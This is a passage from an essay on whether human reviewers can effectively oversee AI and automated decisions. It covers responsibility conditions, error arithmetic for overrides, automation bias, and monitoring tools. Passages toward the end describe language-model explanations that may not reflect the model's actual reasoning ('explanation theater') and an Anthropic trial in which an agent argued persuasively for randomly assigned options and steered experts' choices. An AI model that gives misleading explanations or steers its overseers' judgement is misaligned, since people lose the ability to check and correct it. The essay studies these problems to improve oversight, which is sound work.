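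*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would achieve. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score teaching videos. One video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 at first accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The participants didn't know enough biology, though they were free to give any score and nothing suggests that they were careless or ill-intentioned. In this case, the AI judge that Dong and colleagues were testing found the mistake.

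*Self-control* means being able to choose any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The employee at the wheel could brake or steer at any time, but had had nothing to do for the 19 minutes the car had been driving itself. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, recount that the employee had been looking down since six seconds before the impact, allegedly at a phone. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not warn the employee until 0.2 seconds before it. That was too late for anyone relying on the warning to brake, though someone watching the road might have had time. Sterz and colleagues note that when people become careless because a system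 is reliable, the fault could lie in their self-control or in their intentions.

To illustrate the need for *fitting intentions*, Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. This person may understand the software perfectly and have full control over the results. Less dramatic versions of this problem occur in ordinary workplaces. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices when the two differed. Staff had to validate the notices. The EDPS thinks that in theory they had the power and understanding to override them, but management rewarded volume, and many employees processed notices without a proper review.

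Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. The racist overseer is therefore responsible for the unfair rejections but useless as a safeguard. The nurse whose corrections never reach the queue is not responsible for the patient's wait, even if the nurse's name is on the record.

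This account is hard to apply because it depends on the word "sufficient." Sterz and colleagues leave the word vague on purpose, since different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. To find out whether its nurses know enough, a hospital has to look at what happens when they review outputs, because the definition doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough.

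In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) keep the requirements of knowledge and power but judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. They also divide the work among several people. In their example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects its report on one patient, a clinical safety officer watches for signs that the tool is getting worse, and a committee can restrict it to certain groups of patients. A radiologist who can't repair the tool can therefore pass the problem to somebody who can. This partly answers Crootof and colleagues' complaint that regulators concentrate on the individual at the moment of decision. However, when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that sharing the work creates a new risk, because two official overseers could each leave a problem to the other.

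They also divide the overseer's job into smaller steps, which helps to locate a failure. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must then be able to act, and a workable action must exist. A low blood-pressure reading might be missing from the nurse's screen, or the nurse might miss it among 40 alerts or wrongly think it normal for that patient. Better training might help with the misreading, but it would not supply the missing number.

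### How often the person can change the result

How much a capable reviewer can achieve also depends on when the system lets them contribute. Chiodo and colleagues describe this with a model from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can calculate. In this model, a program pauses at certain points, takes an answer from a person and uses it to continue. A pause counts as a *real query* only if different answers leave different sets of final results possible. The option of stopping the program altogether doesn't count as a real query.

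If the program makes no real queries, the person can only stop it or let it finish. Chiodo and colleagues call this *trivial monitoring*. If the program makes exactly one query, and the person's answer becomes the final result, the arrangement is an *endpoint action*. If it makes more, possibly with no fixed limit, the person and the program pass the work back and forth in an *involved interaction*. A route planner could work in any of these ways. It could present a driver with one route to accept or reject, present several to choose from, or take the driver's decisions throughout, from when to leave to how many stops to make.

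The classification is based on what a person could change, so it can't distinguish evaluation from approval. A triage nurse who can enter any level has an endpoint action, even on a night when they confirm everything without looking. The classification also understates the power to refuse. An editor who can only print or reject an article may still read every line and have excellent reasons for the decision. The label "trivial" is odd for this power, since Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a process can be a crucial safety role.

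Still, they make a good case that more involvement is usually better. Each real query is a chance for something the person knows or values to affect the result. A doctor could mention that a patient refuses blood transfusions before the software ranks the treatments. The person also learns from the questions. Software that runs from start to finish without input is one large black box. Pausing to ask whether a patient's chest pain began during exercise divides it into smaller ones, because the question gives the doctor some idea of which factors the software uses. Several small questions can also be easier for a person to handle than one large choice. In principle, a program could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single list of every possible combination of answers, but the list would have more than a million entries.

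Asking a person more questions doesn't guarantee them more influence. The program might not use the answers, the person might tire of giving them, and a long series of minor exchanges can look like close engagement while hardly affecting the result.

Chiodo and colleagues also identify a trade-off, which they consider unavoidable, between explaining a decision and attributing legal responsibility for it. Suppose a patient dies after a treatment that came out of 30 exchanges between a doctor and a program. The log of questions and answers explains much of the decision, but each answer influenced the next question, so it is hard to say whose contribution led to the death. If the doctor had instead accepted a finished plan from the program, an investigator could establish the doctor's part immediately but would learn almost nothing about how the program produced the plan.

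The log might ease this problem more than Chiodo and colleagues allow, because investigators could rerun the program with one of the doctor's answers changed. This would work well for a late answer, but changing an early one might lead to questions that the doctor never had to answer. Attribution in the simpler arrangement may also be less clear than it seems. The doctor accepted the plan, but a doctor who could not see how the program produced it may have lacked epistemic access. If so, on the account of Sterz and colleagues, the doctor was not morally responsible for the plan's flaws.

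### When review adds errors

Even sincere evaluation can increase the number of errors, because reviewers sometimes overturn correct outputs. Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. As a share of all cases, review removes *d* × *e* errors and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). It reduces the total only if

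*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

A system that is wrong in 5 percent of 1,000 cases produces 50 wrong outputs and 950 correct ones. A hurried reviewer who catches 30 percent of the errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of the correct outputs corrects 15 errors but adds 19, so the total rises from 50 to 54. A careful reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly overturns 1 percent of the correct outputs corrects 40 and adds about 10, which leaves about 20.

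At this error rate, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one to reduce the total number of errors. The hurried reviewer is only 15 times as likely, and the careful reviewer 80 times. But if the system's error rate falls to 1 percent, the ratio must exceed 99. In 1,000 cases, the careful reviewer would then catch 8 of the 10 errors and add about 10 more, leaving the hospital slightly worse off than with no review.

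In practice the careful reviewer would probably catch fewer than 8. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so *d* tends to fall as the system improves.

Dong and colleagues measured something close to *d* and *f*. They replaced some of their AI judge's scores with false ones and asked the 12 raters how much they agreed with each score. The raters disagreed with 44 percent of the false scores and with 10 percent of the correct ones. The table applies these rates to the same 1,000 cases.

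| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors remaining | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Hurried | 15 | 19 | 54 | 34 |
| Careful | 40 | about 10 | about 20 | about 50 |
| At the rates of Dong and colleagues | 22 | 95 | 123 | 117 |

A reviewer with these rates would help only if the system erred in more than about 18.5 percent of cases. The comparison is rough, because Dong and colleagues counted a score as correct if it was within one point of their reference score on a five-point scale, so some of the false alarms may have been reasonable disagreements. Disagreeing with a score is also less drastic than overturning a decision. But every false score was at least two points from the original, and the raters caught only 29 percent of those exactly two points away, so subtler errors would probably be even harder to catch. Seeing the AI's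 genuine assessments did help the raters, whose own scores then moved closer to the reference.

The inequality counts all errors equally, however serious they are. A hospital can weight them by severity, as it does when it sets a triage threshold. If each error caught is *k* times as bad as each error added, review does more good than harm when *k* × *d* × *e* exceeds *f* × (1 − *e*). For the hurried reviewer, this is true when *k* is above about 1.3.

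Policymakers often overlook the errors that reviewers add. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and expect to get the best of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Gaube and colleagues set out three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving *synergy*, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone. The hurried reviewer detects errors but does not achieve synergy, which also requires leaving correct outputs alone.

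### What override rates and timings can show

A hospital seldom knows *d* or *f*, because calculating them requires the right answer in every case. It can easily measure how often nurses override the software and how long they take, and both are evidence about whether the nurses evaluate its outputs.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. EDPS thinks this raises a question about how independent the officers' judgement was. The agreement rate alone can't answer it, because if VioGén were right 95 percent of the time, perfect reviewers would agree with it at that rate, and so would officers who overrode one case in 20 at random. A high override rate is also inconclusive. In the table above, the reviewer with the most overrides leaves the most errors, and Sterz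 and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed. If a hospital set its nurses a target for overrides, they would probably meet it without evaluating the outputs.

An override rate of zero is more informative if the hospital knows the system makes mistakes. A reviewer who sees 50 wrong outputs and objects to none has missed or knowingly approved each one.

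Review times are most useful as evidence when they are very short. Nobody can read a ten-page file in two seconds, and an insurer's doctor who signs hundreds of refusals in a batch can't have judged each one. But some proper checks are quick. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Sterz and colleagues even count a split-second lunge for a stop button as a real decision. A long review time is weak evidence of evaluation, because the reviewer may have been on the phone. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, can also affect someone who reads slowly.

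Planting errors is a more direct test. Some airport X-ray systems insert images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tell the screener whether they caught them. This measures *d*, and adding cases that experts have confirmed as correct would measure *f*. Planted errors could also distinguish the nurse who checks a perfect system from the colleague who only clicks, because they briefly make the system's output wrong. An emergency department would have to withdraw the false level before it affected a patient, and nurses who suspected a test might look harder than usual.

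The hospital could also ask nurses for their reasons. But asking only after an override may discourage overrides, because Sterz and colleagues warn that people may let an output stand when they expect to have trouble justifying a change. Also asking about a random sample of confirmations would make nurses less likely to agree just to avoid explaining themselves, and would show whether those who agreed had reasons for it.

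## What the reviewer must be able to know

A nurse who confirms the software's triage level might cite a fact about the patient ("Her lips are blue"), cite the software's record ("It gets chest pain right 19 times in 20"), or make a claim about how the software reached this output ("It chose level 2 because her blood pressure was low"). A reviewer can know any one of these without the others. The hospital's data team may know the record exactly without having met the patient, and an experienced nurse may see at a glance that the patient is very ill without knowing anything about the software.

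Buddeberg holds in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* that a human in the loop must be able to understand the decisions an AI system proposes, and so must be familiar enough with how that particular system works. Few people would deny that a reviewer has to know the case, but philosophers disagree about whether the reviewer can rely on a system's good track record without knowing the reasons behind an output. In many current systems, even the engineers can't fully trace those reasons.

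### The duty to find out

Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, describes AI as an "epistemic plug" that takes over part of a person's deliberation. In her example, someone has to decide whether to adopt an animal they can't see. They have only the output of a classifier with a high success rate, which rates the animal in a photograph as most likely a dog. But every wolf in its training photographs was standing in snow, so the classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow. It may classify a wolf on a lawn as a dog, and the adopter doesn't know this.

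Babushkina thinks that before acting, the adopter should first ask how to avoid bringing a wolf home, rather than who will be to blame if the animal bites a child, because a person can be ready to take the blame and still do nothing to prevent the bite. The adopter therefore has a duty to examine whether the output is a good reason to believe the animal is a dog. If it isn't, they don't know enough to decide whether the animal is a dog or a wolf. They can then hold off and look for other confirmation, or go ahead knowing that they are risking other people's safety.

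Babushkina goes further, arguing that nobody should rely on AI in a decision without another way of checking the truth, because nothing guarantees that the classifier will be right about a new case. This asks too much, since we reasonably rely on blood tests, which offer no guarantee either. The example is persuasive for a narrower reason: the classifier's success rate came from photographs unlike the one being classified. If it had been right about 99 percent of a large and varied set, including wolves in summer, it would be odd to call a correct belief based on it lucky. The adopter therefore has a duty to find out whether the classifier was tested on cases like this one.

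Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, an Oxford thesis, breaks the corresponding duty of a doctor into six questions:

1. What does the model recommend?
2. What explanation does it give?
3. How accurate is it in a case like this one?
4. How much should the explanation change the doctor's confidence in it?
5. How reliable is the doctor by comparison?
6. How much weight should the recommendation therefore get?

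A doctor inevitably takes a position on all six questions. A doctor who glances at the recommendation, finds it unconvincing and carries on has in effect given it a weight of zero. For the third question, Mishra recommends using the accuracy figure for the narrowest group of cases that has one. A model for diagnosing children's diseases may have an excellent overall score, but that score may be little evidence of its accuracy on encephalitis, and it is no evidence of its accuracy on adults, though a busy doctor might use it on one.

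In Mishra's view, doctors need access to the answers but don't have to work them out themselves. A triage nurse with three to five minutes per patient can't look up validation studies, so most of this duty falls on the hospital. It could tell nurses in advance which patients the software handles badly.

### Whether a good record is enough

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a person can be justified in believing an output without knowing how the system produced it. For example, staff may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program if the program is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence for reliability. Engineers can compare the program's answers with known solutions and experimental data, and can check that a result isn't an artefact of some simplification in the model.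 The other two are the history of successes and failures with such programs and the judgement of experts.

They doubt that making an opaque model understandable would remove the need for such evidence. A common method is to run a second program that represents the model's workings, perhaps as a decision tree. A doctor who reads the tree has to trust that it matches the model, and the second program is opaque too.

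This objection doesn't apply to models simple enough to read directly, but those may be less accurate. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out and then opposes the philosopher Alex John London's argument against accepting that loss of accuracy. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. London thinks that what matters most to patients is that a treatment works. If an opaque model finds 90 cancers in 100 and a readable one finds 85, choosing the readable one means missing five more cancers.

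Hatherley and colleagues reply that those five patients benefit only if their doctors act on the output. If doctors ignored a tenth of the opaque model's 90 correct warnings and none of the readable model's 85, they would treat 81 cancers with the opaque model and 85 with the readable one. This is a good reason to measure patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. It doesn't show that readable models are better, because training might overcome doctors' distrust of opaque models, and an explanation can also make people too willing to follow a wrong output.

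A model's record can also go out of date, because its accuracy depends on conditions that change, whereas aspirin works as it did a century ago. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a model that has correctly learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still diagnoses severe cancer there. Some patients have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. Nobody notices, because a patient who recovers after needless surgery looks like a success.

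A doctor who could see that the model was relying on the postcode might remember that the factory had closed. Repeated testing could also reveal the problem, though Véliz and colleagues think detecting the overtreatment would take randomised trials. Knowing the model's reasons can help a doctor notice the problem with less effort than testing, even if the model's track record is what justifies trusting it in the first place.

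The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability justifies acting on an output. Their example is a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. If the predicted risk is raised, some doctors would give antibiotics at once and others would wait for symptoms, since the drugs have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first. Knowing how accurate the program is doesn't show which group is right, so somebody has to deliberate.

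The doctor can deliberate only if the program leaves the value judgement to them. Véliz and colleagues point out that a program recommending a course of chemotherapy may already have weighed a longer life against more pain, and that the patient and doctor can't tell how. A record of accurate forecasts may be enough for a doctor to believe "this baby has a 12 percent risk of infection". To accept the recommendation "give antibiotics", the doctor also has to know which harms the designers considered and how much weight they gave each one. The hospital can get that information from the designers without anyone tracing the model's calculations.

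### What the affected person can ask for

The case for requiring reasons is stronger when the reviewer has to justify the decision to someone it disadvantages. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn’t me!* describes recruiters who follow a system's recommendations without knowing why it makes them or whether they reflect a hidden bias. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022) that a reviewer needs an explanation of the recommendation to be responsible for the decision. They focus on cases where the reviewer and the system disagree. A recruiter who likes an applicant and sees only "reject" can't tell whether the system has found a forged diploma or penalised a career break.

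Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explaining a judgement from justifying it. "The system marked you down for your address" may fully explain a rejection, but it does not justify it. A surgeon who cannot explain a scan-reading program at all can still justify an operation by saying that the program is right about such tumours 95 percent of the time and that a biopsy agreed.

The surgeon's answer satisfies the patient because both want a correct diagnosis. A rejected job applicant can object that the employer should judge her on her own record, even if people from her postcode do leave their jobs sooner. She can make this objection only if she learns that her postcode counted, and a high accuracy rate doesn't answer it. Reliability therefore seems to be a stronger justification in medicine than in hiring, where people can object to the grounds of a decision as well as to its accuracy.

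In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision, including a specific decision by a bureaucracy. If they are right, the recruiter may owe the applicant only a fair process and a way to correct mistakes, though the applicant would still have trouble correcting a mistake she can't see. For medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

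There is also a way to learn something about a single output without either an explanation or a track record. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) imagine Unica, a university employee who oversees a program that scores applicants for a PhD. She has to spot unfair scores, and checking every file by hand would be slow and error-prone. Their monitor looks for applicants, real or invented, who closely resemble the one in front of her but receive very different scores. If *x* and *y* are two applicants and *P* is the scoring program, it checks whether

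distance between *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*) ≤ *f*(distance between *x* and *y*),

where *f* sets how large a gap in scores a given difference between applicants may produce. If two applicants have almost the same grades and test results but score 82 and 51, something has probably gone wrong, and Unica knows which file to open. The monitor would miss a program that was unfair in a smooth and consistent way, such as one that gave too much weight to the ranking of an applicant's university.

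### Deferring to a more reliable system

A reviewer who knows the case and the system's record may disagree with the system's verdict. The reviewer could defer, which means adopting the verdict because the system is reliable, not because the reviewer has examined its reasons. The argument for deference leads to a dilemma about whether the reviewer is useful.

1. If the system is more reliable than the reviewer, and the reviewer has no extra information, the system is more likely to be right when they disagree. Overriding it will usually make things worse.
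2. A reviewer who accepts this will always defer, and the results will be the same as with no reviewer.
3. If the system is less reliable, the reviewer should overrule it at every disagreement, and it is hard to see why the hospital uses it.

It is often less clear than this implies whether the model or the human is more reliable. Mishra discusses a 2019 meta-analysis in which models detected 88.6 percent of disease in medical images and clinicians 79.4 percent. When the comparison was limited to the best model and the best clinicians in each study, reading the same images, the figures were 87 and 86.4 percent. Models have improved since, but a hospital still has to compare its system with its own staff. The children's diagnosis model that Mishra uses as an example did better than junior doctors and worse than senior ones, so the right policy would depend on the doctor's seniority.

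A less reliable system can also be useful. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine. Such software could raise many false alarms and still be worth having, because it might catch what a tired pathologist had missed.

The first step of the dilemma is the hardest to escape, and numbers show how much it proves. Take a yes/no question, such as whether a patient needs urgent care, and suppose for now that the two answers are equally common. The system is right 95 percent of the time and the nurse 80 percent, and their errors are independent, so that knowing one is wrong tells you nothing about the other. In 1,000 cases:

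- the system is right and the nurse wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 190;
- the system is wrong and the nurse right in 0.05 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 40.

The nurse and the system disagree 230 times, and the system is right in 190 of these cases, or 83 percent. A nurse who overrode the system every time they disagreed would raise the number of errors from 50 to 200.

Suppose the system classifies a patient as not urgent, the nurse disagrees, and the patient's daughter then mentions that her mother fainted twice that morning, which nobody had entered in the record. If such news is ten times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right, the odds that the system is right fall from 190:40 to 190:400. Its chance of being right is now 190/590, or about 32 percent, so the nurse should override it. This holds only if she hadn't already considered the fainting in reaching her own verdict, because otherwise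 she would be counting it twice.

With these accuracies, evidence justifies an override when it is at least 4.75 (190/40) times as likely if the system is wrong as if it is right. This threshold depends heavily on the accuracies.

| System right | Reviewer right | System right when they disagree | How many times likelier the new evidence must be if the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 68% | 2.1 |
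| 95% | 80% | 83% | 4.75 |
| 99% | 90% | 92% | 11 |
| 99% | 80% | 96% | 24.75 |

As systems improve, a vague sense that something is wrong justifies an override less often, but a solid fact that the system never received can still justify one. The most useful things a nurse can know are therefore facts the software lacks. Mishra notes that doctors usually have such information, such as a family history that isn't given to a model that reads scans. To avoid confusion, Mishra suggests that the doctor first form a view from the same evidence as the model, then compare the two views, and only then add the other information.

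In practice, the system's errors and the nurse's are seldom independent, since a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If the nurse were right only half the time when the system erred, but still right 80 percent of the time overall, the system would be right in 175 of 200 disagreements, or 87.5 percent.

It also matters how common urgent cases are. Suppose only one patient in ten is urgent, and both the software and the nurse are as accurate with urgent patients as with the others. When the software rates a patient "not urgent" and the nurse rates the same patient "urgent", the software is right 171 times out of 175. After the news about the fainting, its chance of being right is still 81 percent. The nurse should probably escalate even though the software is more likely to be right, because there is a 19 percent chance that the patient is urgent. If a hospital considers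 a missed critical illness nine times as bad as a false alarm, that judgment implies escalating once the chance of urgency reaches 10 percent.

Hospitals can supplement arithmetic with tests on past cases. Mishra suggests comparing policies such as always deferring, never deferring, or deferring only under certain conditions, to see which produces the most correct diagnoses.

### Whether a model's explanation shows its reasons

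A nurse could more easily tell what the software had missed if it could explain its results. Many systems appear to do this, some by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the result and others by displaying a similar past case. Hatherley and colleagues object that such explanations only approximate the model's calculations and leave most of them out. If a program reports a high risk and highlights an area of a breast scan that a radiologist has already judged harmless, the radiologist learns little about why the program's result differs.

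Language models can write out their reasons in fluent prose, but that text may not be part of how they reached the answer. *The AI Black Box*, from MGH CLAI, a group at Massachusetts General Hospital, distinguishes two situations. On a hard problem, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out the intermediate steps, so the text is part of the work. On an easy one, such as an obvious abnormality in an X-ray, it may not need the text and may write an explanation only because it has learned to. This second kind of transparency is less stable and could disappear. The paper also warns of "explanation theater" and says that future models may do more of their processing in a form that people can't read.

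A hospital can test an explanation by changing the facts it mentions. If the explanation gives low blood pressure as the reason for level 2, a technician can enter a normal blood pressure and run the case again. If the level stays the same, the low reading was not necessary for the result, though it may have been one of several reasons that were each sufficient. The technician can also change something the explanation left out, such as the patient's postcode. If the level then changes, the explanation omitted a fact that affected the result. A nurse can't do this during a shift, but the hospital could do it for a sample of cases each month.

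An explanation that misrepresents how the model works can still help the reviewer judge the case if the reviewer treats it as an argument to check. For example, the AI judge that Dong and colleagues tested caught the biology mistake that all 12 human raters had missed. A rater can check that criticism in a textbook, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

This works less well against hidden bias. Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant because of her postcode but gives her lack of sales experience as the reason. The recruiter checks her CV, finds that she has never worked in sales, and confirms the rejection. The stated reason is true, but the system may have accepted other applicants with no sales experience. The recruiter would have to compare many applicants to find this out, as Unica's monitor does.

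### What to do when one cannot judge

Reviewers will sometimes know that they can't evaluate an output, perhaps because the subject is beyond them or the record doesn't cover the case. Babushkina's advice to hold off and look for confirmation is sound when waiting does little harm, as when someone is adopting a pet. Mishra points out that suspending belief doesn't much help a critical care doctor, who still has to treat the patient. Similarly, a reviewer who refuses to confirm a triage level can leave the patient without one.

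Referral is often better, and even a reviewer much less accurate than the system can tell which cases to refer. In the example with equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent patients, the 230 disagreements contain 40 of the system's 50 errors. A nurse who sent those cases to a senior doctor, without trying to settle who was right, would be more useful than one who always deferred to the software or always overrode it. The nurse has to form a view before seeing the software's, or the disagreements may never appear. The hospital also needs a senior doctor with time to review 230 cases.

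If nobody else is available and the patient can't wait, the nurse may reasonably follow the more reliable source, but should say so. When the system and the nurse judge the case independently and agree, they are right in 760 of 770 cases, an error rate of 1.3 percent. If the nurse defers to the system, the error rate is the system's 5 percent. A doctor who sees both the software's level and the nurse's confirmation in the record will naturally take them for two opinions, and will think the level is almost four times less likely to be wrong than it is.

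Refusing to sign is right when the signature would be a false statement, for instance when the form certifies that the signer personally assessed the patient. For ordinary cases, the hospital could add a second button marked "followed without assessment". Some nurses would use it to save time, but if nurses pressed it for half of all patients, the hospital would know that half of its triage levels came from the software alone.

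## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs, and what helps

A button marked "followed without assessment" helps only if the nurse knows she hasn't assessed the patient. Reviewers also accept wrong outputs that they believe they have judged, even when they have the time, authority and knowledge to object. Automation bias accounts for much of this and leads to two kinds of error. A nurse makes an error of *commission*, acting on wrong advice, when she confirms level 4 for a patient with blue lips because the screen shows level 4. She makes an error of *omission* when she overlooks a worsening infection because no alert appeared. An approval button can prevent only errors of commission, because there is nothing to approve when the software raises no alarm.

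Researchers first studied these errors in control rooms and cockpits. In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that industrial plants install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. She also doubted that anyone, however motivated, could keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happened on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, later studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both kinds of error with automated systems that did not use AI.

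People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct outputs. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement and shot it down. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious would produce more errors like this one.

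### How reviewers stop checking

Automation bias can start with good experience. Suppose triage software assigns the wrong urgency level to one patient in 50. Even if every nurse checked every level, more than a third would find no errors in their first 50 patients and might reasonably conclude that the software was excellent. A nurse who then checks less will also find fewer errors, so the software will seem to improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make people more likely to miss its remaining errors.

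Repetition also makes reviewers less attentive, even those who still have doubts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners whose AI agents ask permission before they run commands or change files. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful with these requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on their own carelessness.

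Reviewers who do check an output may ask the wrong question about it. Once the screen shows level 4, a nurse is likely to ask whether level 4 is reasonable, and for a borderline patient it usually is. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced them as much as it influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

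Disagreeing also tends to be harder and riskier than agreeing. A nurse can confirm a level with one click, but changing it may mean writing a reason, calling a colleague and explaining the delay. If the change turns out badly, the nurse has nobody to share the blame with. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, and accepting a recommendation can feel like doing nothing.

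A hospital needs to know which of these problems it has before it picks a remedy. If nurses accept wrong outputs because their manager dislikes overrides, rest breaks won't help. Nor will clearer explanations if nurses have stopped reading them.

### Experts who adopt the machine's preference

In a randomised trial at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an AI agent strongly influenced professionals' judgement. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. They made four decisions about how to do the analysis, then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Each decision had two defensible options, and the researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one. The agent made the best honest case for its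 option, and the analysts didn't know that its preference had been randomly assigned.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, adds that the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. Some analysts would therefore probably have recommended the opposite policy if the agent had been randomly assigned different preferences.

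Afterwards, the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. But when they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

No option was wrong, so this isn't automation bias in the strict sense, and it isn't foolish for an analyst to accept a good argument. But the agent would have argued just as well for the other option, and most analysts would apparently have accepted that too. Benanti particularly wants people to make the choices that have more than one defensible answer. In this trial people formally made those choices, but random assignment determined most of them.

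The result also makes asking nurses for their reasons a weaker test of whether they judged an output, because they may repeat the software's reasons. A hospital would learn more by asking them for the best case against the recommendation. When two options are equally acceptable, it could also use Anthropic's method of randomly varying which one the software recommends and counting how often staff follow the recommendation.

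### When people do catch errors

Kahn and colleagues found much less deference in a different kind of task. They showed 236 US Army cadets at West Point pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After answering, the cadets usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything they needed to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

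Most people in this experiment kept their correct answer when the AI suggested a different one. They had already committed to an answer, and they could check the advice in seconds against evidence that didn't come from the AI. A statistical method is much harder to check. Research summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) suggests that automation bias grows as verification gets more complex, and in mammography even very experienced readers did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

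Reviewers can catch errors and still do worse overall than the AI would have done alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen results when the AI was better. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the same experiments would probably favour the combination less today.

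Later results fit this pattern. At Mount Sinai, for instance, adding the nurses' forecasts to those of a more accurate model did not improve the predictions. A person can still add to a stronger model by knowing facts it lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason to expect gains from pairing radiologists with AI, but in the paper's experiment the AI's predictions did not help uniformly.

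The evidence therefore suggests that reviewers catch errors mainly when they are good at the task without help and can quickly check the output against something other than itself. Much of the research on remedies is about creating these conditions where they are missing.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

A hospital could hide the software's recommendation until the nurse has entered a level. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. It is also one of the few remedies for errors of omission, because a nurse who examines the patient first may notice something the software would not have flagged. But people may still change their judgement once they see what the AI prefers. In Anthropic's trial, the agent's preference raised the rate of switching by 53 percentage points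 among analysts who had already taken a side. Judging first also takes much of the time the software was supposed to save, so a busy department might require it only for a random share of patients.

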